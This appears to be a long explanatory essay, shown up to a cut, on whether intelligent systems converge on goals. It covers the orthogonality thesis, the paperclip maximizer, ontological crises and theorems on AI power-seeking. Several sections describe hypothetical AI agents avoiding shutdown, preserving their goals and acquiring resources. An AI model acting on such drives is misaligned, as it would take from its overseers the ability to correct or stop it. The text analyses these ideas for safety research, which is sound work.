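# Whether advanced intelligences converge on common goals, and whether a general theory of intelligence is needed

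## What it would mean for intelligent systems to converge

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether highly intelligent systems tend to develop the same goals. On one view, minds that start out very different come to want the same things as they get smarter, roughly as explorers who land on different beaches of an island end up drawing the same map. On the rival view, a mind's goals depend on how it came about, and more intelligence only makes it better at achieving them. The dispute covers evolved minds (apes, crows, octopuses, people) as well as artificial ones, which raises the question of whether settling it requires a single theory of intelligence for animals, humans and machines.

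In this debate, systems converge when they come to share a feature despite different starting points, and diverge when they come to differ in a feature, whether or not they began alike. Both terms are vague until we specify the feature.

### Intelligence and goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, compared many proposed definitions to find what they had in common. Most treated intelligence as something an agent (anything that acts in pursuit of goals) shows in dealing with its surroundings, and most tied it to achieving some goal and coping when the goal or the surroundings change. Legg and Hutter summarized these features as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this standard, a rat that can feed itself in a sewer, a barn or a ship's hold is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator, which succeeds at only one kind of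 task.

The two also turned the idea into a score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. Those tasks reward every computable kind of result, so a high score requires skill at pursuing whatever a task rewards. The definition therefore doesn't specify which goals an intelligent system will have of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), uses "intelligence" in a similarly narrow sense, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Someone could instead define "intelligence" to include kindness or wisdom. Convergence on good values would then be true by definition, but the same worry would apply to systems that are very good at planning and not "intelligent" in this richer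 sense.

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. A hiker who wants to see the view from a summit also wants boots, a map and a dry morning, but only for the sake of the view. The same goal can be final for one system and instrumental for another. Bostrom notes that people mostly value their own survival for itself, while an artificial agent might value its survival only because it cannot finish its task otherwise. The two cases can look identical from outside, so convergence in goals is much harder to establish than convergence in behavior. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, raise the same difficulty about AI training, which rewards what a system does even though many different goals could lead the system to do it.

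Economists and AI researchers often represent an agent's goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a hiker gives 10 to a summit in sunshine, 4 to a summit in fog and 3 to staying home. With an even chance of sun, the climb has an average utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, which is higher than 3, so the hiker goes. The scale is arbitrary, so 100, 40 and 30 would describe the same preferences. Two agents have the same preferences when they rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same order.

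Real agents fit this picture only loosely. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that even a shopper weighs many factors, such as price, safety, looks, reliability and sustainability, with no fixed way of trading one off against another. He argues that nobody could ever compute a complete utility function for decisions in the open world. The notion is a poor guide to what goes on inside a person or a crow, but it is still useful for stating what it would mean for two systems to want the same thing.

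A superintelligence is a system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a program that beats everyone at one board game does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Most arguments about convergence require only the first definition.

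### Four things that could converge

Abilities are what a system can do. Representations are the internal patterns by which a brain or a neural network (a program made of many simple, adjustable units) encodes its inputs; together they form the system's picture of the world. Unrelated systems might come to share abilities, representations, instrumental goals or final goals, and these four features are easy to confuse.

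Two grandmasters in a title match have about equal ability. If asked in private about the position on the board, they would probably describe it in much the same way, agreeing, for example, that White's king is exposed and Black's knight is stuck in a corner. They also share many instrumental goals, such as keeping their pieces, guarding their kings and saving time on the clock. But they want opposite results. If White's utility is 1 for a White win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a White loss, Black's utility is always 1 minus White's. If both players studied for another ten years, they would understand the game better and agree about it more, but their goals would conflict exactly as much as before.

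The players share a final goal only in a thin sense. Each wants to win, but "that I win" refers to a different outcome depending on who says it, and people fight over outcomes. Two machines that each "want" to keep running also share a goal in this sense, and it makes them rivals when there is electricity for only one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a variant of the example, which a commenter repeats in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. It compares trying to win at chess with trying to win at "suicide chess", where the aim is to lose all one's pieces. The two games have nearly the same rules but opposite goals. The instrumental goals differ too, because a queen is an asset in chess and a burden in suicide chess. A player could understand perfectly how the pieces move and still not know which of the two games to play.

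Systems with similar abilities don't necessarily represent problems in the same way either. A chess engine and a grandmaster may both find the winning move, the engine by checking an enormous number of positions and the grandmaster largely by recognizing a familiar pattern. Systems described as equally intelligent may not even have the same abilities. Genewein and colleagues note that two systems with similar overall scores may be good at quite different things.

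Bostrom's two best-known claims concern different items on this list. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain instrumental goals. The two claims are compatible, and Bostrom holds both.

### Possible, likely or unavoidable

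Claims about convergence also differ in strength. A single pair of unrelated minds that came to share a final goal would show that convergence is possible, but proving it inevitable would require ruling out every exception. The intermediate claim, that convergence is likely, matters most for planning and is the hardest to pin down, because the answer depends on which systems one counts. Convergence might be rare among all the minds that physics allows, common among minds that evolve, and nearly universal among programs that a handful of companies build by similar methods.

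People switch between these claims without noticing. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. If so, convergence on final goals is avoidable, but it could still be very likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes this objection. Armstrong argues against the view that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a small set of goals, but a believer in convergence need only claim that some goals turn up far more often than others. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible but not easy to build in practice.

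### How systems come to be alike

Suppose two systems do turn out alike. There are four mechanisms that could explain it, and they often work together.

A common environment is the simplest explanation for convergence. Two surveyors who have never met will draw the same coastline because both measured the same coast.

The same logical constraints apply to any system, whatever its surroundings. Imagine a gambler who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance of no rain. A bookmaker offers two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if it rains and one paying a dollar if it does not. Each looks fair to the gambler, who buys both, spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Any agent that wants to be safe from such traps has to make its beliefs obey the same rules of probability. Bostrom points out that an agent that never expects to meet a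 clever bookmaker loses little by being incoherent, so it may not bother to be coherent. Logic therefore determines what a coherent agent looks like, but not whether a given intelligent system will be coherent.

A selection pressure is a feature of the surroundings that makes some variants persist or multiply more than others. It acts on a system within its niche, which is the set of conditions, resources and problems to which the system is adapted. *Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (2008) gives the example of two distantly related plant lineages that both evolve tubular red flowers because hummingbirds feed from them. Selection pressures can also act on nonliving things. For example, customers exert a selection pressure on software when they abandon unhelpful programs.

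Similarities count as convergence only if they arose separately, not if they were inherited from a common ancestor. *Defining homology and homoplasy in human origins* illustrates this distinction with whales, sharks and humans. Whales, including dolphins, resemble sharks in their streamlined bodies and fins. But dolphins descend from four-legged land mammals and evolved that shape separately, after their ancestors returned to the water. A whale's flipper looks nothing like a human arm from the outside, but *How do we know evolution has occurred?* describes the same arrangement of bones inside both: one large upper bone, two forearm bones, several wrist bones and a five-digit plan. Whales and humans inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor.

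The distinction matters because people want to use convergence as evidence about systems that nobody has seen yet. The similarity between sharks and dolphins suggests that fast swimming in open water favors a certain shape, so a third lineage that lived the same way should evolve it too. Ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, did have much the same spindle-shaped bodies. The five-digit limb, however, supports predictions only about descendants of the animal that first had it, not about other lineages such as octopuses.

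For machines too, the test is whether the systems worked something out independently or copied it from one source. Heylighen argues that language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, absorb human values along with human knowledge. If two of them both produce text condemning cruelty, they may simply have learned this from the same writing. By contrast, two networks that learn to detect edges and faces from separate sets of photographs have done so independently. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish common data from a common environment.

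Shared ancestry partly explains even a seemingly clear biological case of convergence. *Flexibility of Heterocercal Tails* attributes the similarity of sharks, marine mammals and ichthyosaurs to the same laws of physics, selection for performance, and an inherited vertebrate genome that has changed relatively little. Biologists also disagree about why convergence happens. *Body-axis organization in tetrapods* distinguishes an "externalist" view, that selection keeps producing the best solution to a repeated problem, from an "internalist" one, that developing bodies can produce only a limited range of forms. The distinction matters for applying lessons from animals to machines, because a best solution might apply to both, while a limit on how vertebrate embryos grow would not apply to machines.

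Whether two systems have converged depends on exactly what we compare. Squid and humans evolved complex lens eyes independently, but *Pax6*, a gene they inherited from a common ancestor, helps control how both kinds of eye develop. A claim about convergence therefore has to name the systems and the feature, and sometimes the level of detail.

### Why it matters, and what a general theory would add

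If intelligence brought good values with it, AI designers could concentrate on making systems capable and expect decency to follow. If it does not, they have to build in those values themselves and check that they succeeded. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett suspect that many people assume, without saying so, that intelligence does bring good values. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) explains why this assumption has some intuitive appeal: other things being equal, a smarter person should reason better and know more, including about morality. But the supporting examples are all human, and humans share a species and much of a culture. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so agreement among clever people may be largely due to the similarity of their minds.

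The hope for moral convergence usually rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If there are such truths, a sufficiently good reasoner might discover them. Rendall and colleagues call convergence on moral insight philosophically contested, and add that a superintelligence might recognize the insights and still not act on them. Convergence could also be bad news, because designers would have more to do if unrelated systems reliably came to share only the goals of acquiring resources and protecting themselves.

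A general theory of intelligence would be a single account meant to explain and predict features of any intelligent system, whatever it is made of. Even defining intelligence is proving difficult. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, says that no existing definition is widely accepted, and wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether the comparison is between two people or two AI agents. A shared definition would let researchers compare a crow with a chatbot, but a theory would also have to specify what the two must have in common, and under what conditions. The physics of moving water helps explain the shape of swimming animals, whatever their ancestry, but not what they hunt. A theory of intelligence might likewise explain a great deal about a system's abilities without predicting its final goals.

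The evidence comes from several fields and includes a thought experiment about paperclips, a set of theorems about power, an argument that wiser minds would agree about morality, the record of animal intelligence, and the effects of competition among AI systems. Experiments on present AI models test whether they share values and whether they form the same picture of the world. Three proposed general theories, and a dispute over whether any such theory is needed, are relevant to how far findings from one kind of mind apply to another.

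## The paperclip maximizer: can any goal go with any intelligence?

The best-known argument against convergence on final goals is a thought experiment about paperclips. A company builds a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine runs the factory superbly, builds more factories, and keeps going long after the company has more paperclips than it could ever sell. It has no grudge against anyone, but farmland, houses and human bodies all contain useful raw material. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the example twice, first to illustrate a completely arbitrary goal and then to show what could happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a design mistake. In the second version, the machine converts the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022),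 a reference entry, explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because people don't have strong feelings about paperclips, as they do about curing cancer or winning wars.

Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine has a reason to keep its goal of making paperclips if that is its one clear top goal. It judges every option by that goal, including the option of changing it, and taking up poetry instead would leave the world with fewer paperclips. Bostrom accepts that this reasoning need not apply to people, who may have no identifiable top goal.

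### The thesis and its exceptions

The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In the 2012 paper that named the thesis, Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other. Nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist. One such agent is brilliant and wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

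The thesis fits the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who believes that a stove is hot will avoid touching it only if they also want to avoid getting burned. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact and still want only paperclips. Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh them, or a very intelligent machine might never form them. Some moral realists disagree, and *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* suggests that a vastly superhuman agent might figure out that some things aren't worth doing.

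Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system can't have a very complicated goal, because storing the goal takes memory and acting on it takes processing power. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid, and can rewrite itself, won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong goes further and says the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

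The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a harder case, in which a man cares normally about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all that "intelligence" means in the thesis. Petersen (2016) doubts this in *Superintelligence as superethical*, using a character called Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there, and on Tuesday she will know the whole plan. This suggests that intelligence does conflict with some goals, namely those that set an agent against its later self. Making paperclips is not one of them, because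 a paperclip maximizer's goal stays the same over time.

### What someone who denies the thesis has to believe

Armstrong defends the thesis largely by spelling out what would follow if it were false. If high intelligence could not go with some goal, such as making paperclips, then no efficient program with that goal could exist. A society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design one, however motivated it was. Armstrong adds that the motive could be a threat, with a powerful being vowing to destroy everyone unless they produce the design and promising that nobody will ever run it. No kind of training or course of evolution could produce such a mind either. He finds this extraordinarily hard to believe.

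A critic could grant that such minds can exist but claim that every superintelligence people actually build will end up with one of a few goals. Some goals would then be impossible to give a superintelligence, even for a builder who knew about the problem and did everything possible to avoid it. Armstrong also proposes a way around any such obstacle. If people could build an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions and answers them accurately, they could connect it to an ordinary human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that yields the most paperclips. Together the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so the critic has to claim that nobody could ever build the oracle.

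This is a strong argument against the idea that some goals are out of reach in principle. It is weaker on what builders can do in practice, and Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build. Builders might fail to give a machine the goal they chose because nobody knows how to do it. Armstrong replies that such accidents should give machines a wider range of goals. That seems right if the accidents are random, but accidents with a common cause, such as similar training data, could leave machines with similar goals.

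### Weak and strong forms

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that, for any goal an agent could feasibly plan for, an intelligent agent with that goal is possible. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special twist or defect, and that the only difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal.

His argument for the strong form begins with aliens who offer humans a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble planning for this. They would study metallurgy, keep themselves fed, and maintain good relations with steel suppliers. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to solve the same practical problems, so it should be able to plan equally well. The strong form would be false if, for example, a machine had to be somewhat less intelligent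 to want paperclips, because a smarter one would notice that they are pointless.

A small program shows how the same skill can serve opposite goals. In the program, a van crosses a town of nine blocks, moving only right or down. Its driver earns money on some blocks and pays a toll on others.

| Start | +2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | −4 | +5 |
| −2 | +1 | Finish |

The program adds up the values of the three blocks between start and finish for each of the six possible routes and picks the route with the highest total. We then flip every sign, as if the van's owner wanted to lose money, and run the program again.

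| Route | Total with the first table | Total with the flipped table |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, down, down | 6 | −6 |
| right, down, right, down | 3 | −3 |
| right, down, down, right | −1 | 1 |
| down, right, right, down | 4 | −4 |
| down, right, down, right | 0 | 0 |
| down, down, right, right | 2 | −2 |

The same program finds the best route both times, scoring 6 with the first table and 1 with the flipped one. Each run takes twelve additions and five comparisons. If we rewrote the program to handle a whole city, both owners would benefit. Armstrong makes the same point about any agent built around a separate utility function, but concedes that many systems, including neural networks and humans, aren't built that way.

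So planning skill and goals can be separate, but here they are separate because we stored them in different places. Another driver might memorize the best route for the first table, which takes no planning on the day. But with the flipped table, that route scores −6, the worst of the six. Training often produces something closer to the memorized route, with skill and goal learned together, so nobody can swap one and keep the other. The weak form still holds, because someone could train a second driver on the flipped table, but the example doesn't show which goals real training will produce.

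Trained systems may not even have one stable set of goals to swap. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 4,335 tasks that force a choice between values, set in 394 simulated environments. It also compared how four mainstream models answered multiple-choice questions with how they acted as agents on matching tasks, and found that the same model's priorities differed strikingly between the two. Such a system is hard to place on Bostrom's graph.

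### From possible to probable

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) words the thesis more carefully than most people do, as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals. People often use the thesis as if it meant that a superintelligence will probably have strange goals. But an outcome can be very likely without being guaranteed, as when a baby is born with ten fingers, so the thesis doesn't show that strange goals are likely.

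AI developers choose their data, methods and tests for a purpose, so the odds that a superintelligence will care about humans depend on how reliably those choices produce the intended goals. The orthogonality thesis contains no information about that reliability. A common argument is that a superintelligence is unlikely to care about humans because only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible minds do. This follows only if someone picks a mind blindly. Meaningful English sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of letters, but most of what English speakers type is meaningful.

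Heylighen calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is full of values, in that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. As a claim about what is likely, this is compatible with the weak form. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring, and denies only that an artificial mind must do so. His own claim about likelihood is that a machine with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

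Petersen gives a good reason to doubt this. Unlike calculating the digits of pi, maximizing paperclips is not a simple goal. A programmer would have to settle countless questions in advance, such as whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, clips that snap as soon as anyone uses them, or clips in a computer simulation.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the paperclip maximizer shows intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but rejects the assumption that such a narrow goal would survive open-ended reflection.

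### When the concepts change

Petersen's questions lead to a deeper objection. We state goals in concepts, and concepts change as understanding grows. Suppose that a machine's first model of the world contains solid objects, some of them labeled "paperclip", and that its utility function counts those. The machine then learns more physics and adopts a model that contains only quantum fields. Nothing in the new model has the label "paperclip", so the utility function has nothing to count. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. (An ontology, in this sense, is an agent's model of what exists.)

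De Blanc's remedy is a translation from the new model back to the old one. For each new state, the translation gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc's program looks for a translation that allows either model to be used to make the other's predictions. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

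De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the program matched the ends to the ends and split the middle square of the new corridor about evenly between the two old middle squares. The goal carried over perfectly, with a utility of 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else.

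But suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation would give 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle square, so the agent would half-want to stand somewhere that didn't exist in its old model. A paperclip maximizer could face many borderline cases like this, and how it settled them would determine what it built.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. Colthurst (2013) objects that agents rarely need to search for a translation, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. Colthurst's bigger worry is that the translated goal probably isn't the one the agent really wants.

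Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* is more optimistic. After physicists discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles, heat was still real, and people who liked warmth could go on liking it. A paperclip maximizer could likewise go on wanting certain arrangements of atoms. *Ontology identification* considers a harder case, a machine that wants diamonds, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Once the machine learns that atoms have parts, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and learning more physics won't settle the question.

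*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent's concept is certain to be recoverable from another's. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden concepts, each of which fully accounts for how the parts are related. The first agent's concept is guaranteed to be recoverable from the second's, whatever the second's is, exactly when the first agent's concept can be worked out from either part alone. This condition is necessary because the second agent's concept might be just a full description of one part.

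Temperature passes the test because we can determine it from any region of a gas in equilibrium, and once we know it, the details of one region give us no more information about a distant one. "Paperclip" is a less obvious candidate, because whether something is a paperclip depends partly on what people could do with it. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent could recover the old concept, and the agent might no longer care about it.

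### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor uses the problem of changing concepts to argue against strong orthogonality. Taylor also rejects the opposite view, the diagonality thesis that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The main reason is that the standard accounts of ideal rationality don't specify an agent's utility function. Taylor thinks becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals, but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. For example, paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence, but become an increasingly awkward goal for a mind that thinks in terms of deeper physics.

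Taylor also doubts that beliefs and goals are separate parts of an agent. The main evidence is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the algorithm can end up with almost any probability for these, so more reasoning does not lead to one fixed set of probabilities. But the probabilities shift as the algorithm makes them more consistent, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. If goals behave like these probabilities, an agent has no fixed goal that reasoning leaves unchanged. This is an argument by analogy, and Taylor says that the arguments on both sides fall short of mathematical rigor. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, so nearly diagonal, though it isn't clear what the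 number measures.

These arguments are a problem for the strong form, because keeping a goal through a change of concepts looks like extra work that the alien bargain leaves out. They are less of a problem for the weak form, which requires only one possible design that can keep its goal. They apply to good values too, since "person" and "happiness" are no easier to find among quantum fields than "paperclip", and a machine with kind goals would have the same trouble keeping them. In a comment on Taylor's essay, Wei Dai points out that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some fit ours, then aligning AI with human values seems as important as ever.

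## The power-seeking theorems: do different goals lead to the same means?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals need some of the same means. For example, a paperclip maximizer and a machine that calculates the digits of pi both need electricity, and both need to stay switched on. If the idea is right, people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence without knowing its final goals. Several researchers have tried to prove it mathematically, and their results make it much clearer which predictions need no knowledge of an agent's goals.

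### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. It predicts that goal-seeking systems will protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and try to understand and improve themselves. It concludes that even an AI with harmless goals could behave harmfully.

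Bostrom has a similar list of five instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, for example, even though filing helps with almost any goal by keeping them out of trouble.

Bostrom also gives exceptions to most items on the list. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives late may find that its competitors have already taken all the resources. With this many exceptions, we need a way to work out how many goals favor a given means, and in what situations.

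### States, actions and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied the question in a simple mathematical setting called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the next state depends on that action and sometimes also on chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters, so a reward three steps away counts for γ³ of its full value. An optimal agent always acts to get the highest possible discounted total reward.

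Imagine a robot in an entrance hall. It can switch itself off for good or walk into a corridor. From the corridor it has to enter the kitchen, the garden or the library, where it stays forever. We don't know what the robot wants, so we draw a reward between 0 and 1 at random for each state, with every value equally likely.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible reward functions. In symbols,

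power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

A robot that is off has no choices left and gets the same reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the off state has a power of 1/2. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of n random draws between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average, so the corridor has a power of 3/4. An action "seeks power" in this technical sense if it leads to a state with more power than the alternative does.

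### How often the corridor is the better choice

A very patient robot, with γ close to 1, chooses almost entirely by the reward of the state it ends up in. It will switch itself off only if being off has a higher reward than all three rooms. Since we drew the four rewards independently from the same distribution, each is the highest with probability 1/4, so the best end state is one of the rooms beyond the corridor with probability 3/4.

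A robot that cares only about the next step compares being off with being in the corridor, and is equally likely to prefer either. For robots in between, entering the corridor is worth (1 − γ) × the corridor's reward + γ × the best room's reward, per step. We drew the reward for being off evenly between 0 and 1, so it falls below any number x in that range with probability x. The chance that the corridor is better therefore equals its average worth, (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. For γ = 0.9, that is 72.5 percent.

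Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, so their theorems don't require independent draws. If the four end states have rewards of 8, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. The off state gets the 8 in six of these, so a patient robot prefers the corridor in the other 18.

The proof works by swapping. Take any reward function that makes switching off the best choice, and swap the rewards of "off" and "kitchen". Now the kitchen is the best end state, so the robot should enter the corridor. Each reward function that favors switching off has its own partner that favors the corridor, so the corridor can't lose the count. The same argument works whenever the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, with the states relabeled. (The exact theorems add conditions on how the two sets of options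 may overlap.)

A patient robot is unlikely to end up shut down because shutdown is a single end state, not because it resembles death. It is just as unlikely to end up in the kitchen, which is also a single end state. But switching off immediately rules out every other end state, while walking into the corridor rules out only one. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends play. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes, so for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the usual score, a patient optimal player avoids dying right away.

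However, the action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3. But going north is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

### When shutdown is the likely favorite

The figure of 3/4 depends on choosing the robot's goals at random. Suppose its designers try to make the robot prefer being off to any other state, and succeed 80 percent of the time. When they fail, the rewards are random, as before. A patient robot then prefers the corridor with probability 0.2 × 3/4, or 15 percent, so the result is reversed.

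Even with a thousand rooms beyond the corridor, the probability rises only to about 20 percent. For switching off to become the more likely choice, the designers need to succeed just over a third of the time with three rooms and only about half the time with a thousand.

The theorem still holds here. The designers' project has four possible versions, each with a different end state as the intended favorite. In the three versions where that favorite is a room, the robot prefers the corridor with probability 95 percent. The robot is therefore likely to prefer the corridor in most versions, as the theorem requires, but the designers are carrying out only one of them.

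Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection with the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the person's values among these four outcomes would favor a crime. But this is almost no evidence about whether the person will commit one, because people don't get their values by random reassignment. Thorstad thinks the same holds for an intelligent machine that has learned about morality from reasonably good but imperfect training.

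Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This is a fair reply. A robot rewarded most for being off is useless, because it switches itself off at once. Designers want a robot that does its work and also lets people stop it, which is harder to specify. How often they would succeed depends on AI training, and we can't work it out by counting reward functions.

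Thorstad's second objection is about what counts as a separate state. He replaces the off state with a "Dreamland" of five states, in each of which the robot does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The robot can move freely among these states but never leave Dreamland. Five of the eight places where it could settle are now in Dreamland, so by the earlier reasoning a patient robot goes there with probability 5/8. Adding more harmless states would raise that probability, so people could apparently make AI safe just by adding enough of them.

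Few people would expect this to work, because a robot that cares about kitchens and gardens would see little difference between dreams. A defender of the theorems could therefore count outcomes separately only when the difference matters to the robot's goal. But then we would need to know something about the goal before counting, and the theorems were supposed to apply without that knowledge.

### Agents that are not optimal

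The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally in a world it can fully observe. As a result, someone buying a lottery ticket oddly counts as having the power to win, because they could in principle pick the winning number. Turner and colleagues suggest instead measuring power by the best plan an agent knows about. They expect their main conclusions to hold for more realistic agents, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

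*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) extends the result to a range of decision-makers, from optimal ones to ones that learn from experience. The extended result depends on whether changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker toward different outcomes. If people can redirect a robot to any of the three rooms as easily as to the off switch, most settings will still send it into the corridor, even if it plans badly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. The extension answers the objection about optimality, but not the one about designers, who choose settings for a reason.

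Turner's view of the original theorems has become much less favorable. In a 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post explaining the theorems, saying that the post was correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it treated rewards unrealistically. The theorems assume that an agent tries to maximize its reward function, but in real training the reward is a signal used to adjust a network, and the resulting system may pursue something else. Turner also wrote that the later work on redirectable decision-makers treats reward functions more realistically.

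### Biases rather than predictions

Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because it takes a long time and they would probably fail. So achieving an instrumental goal can be valuable even when the goal isn't worth pursuing. Gallow then asks what an ideally rational superintelligence, called Sia, would choose if its desires were random.

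In a single decision between two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to choose either, even if the options are buying a faster computer and not buying one. In a single decision among three options, each has between a 25 and a 50 percent chance of being chosen. This is because Gallow lets Sia care about every feature of what happens, including how it reaches an outcome. A Sia that calculates pi, for example, might dislike taking time off to gather resources.

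Gallow finds three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to pick options that leave less to chance. The value of an option with many possible results is an average over those results, and averages tend to fall in the middle, so such an option is rarely the best or the worst available. This bias has no clear connection with Bostrom's list. It may even make Sia less likely to make itself smarter, since Sia can't easily predict what a smarter version of itself would do.

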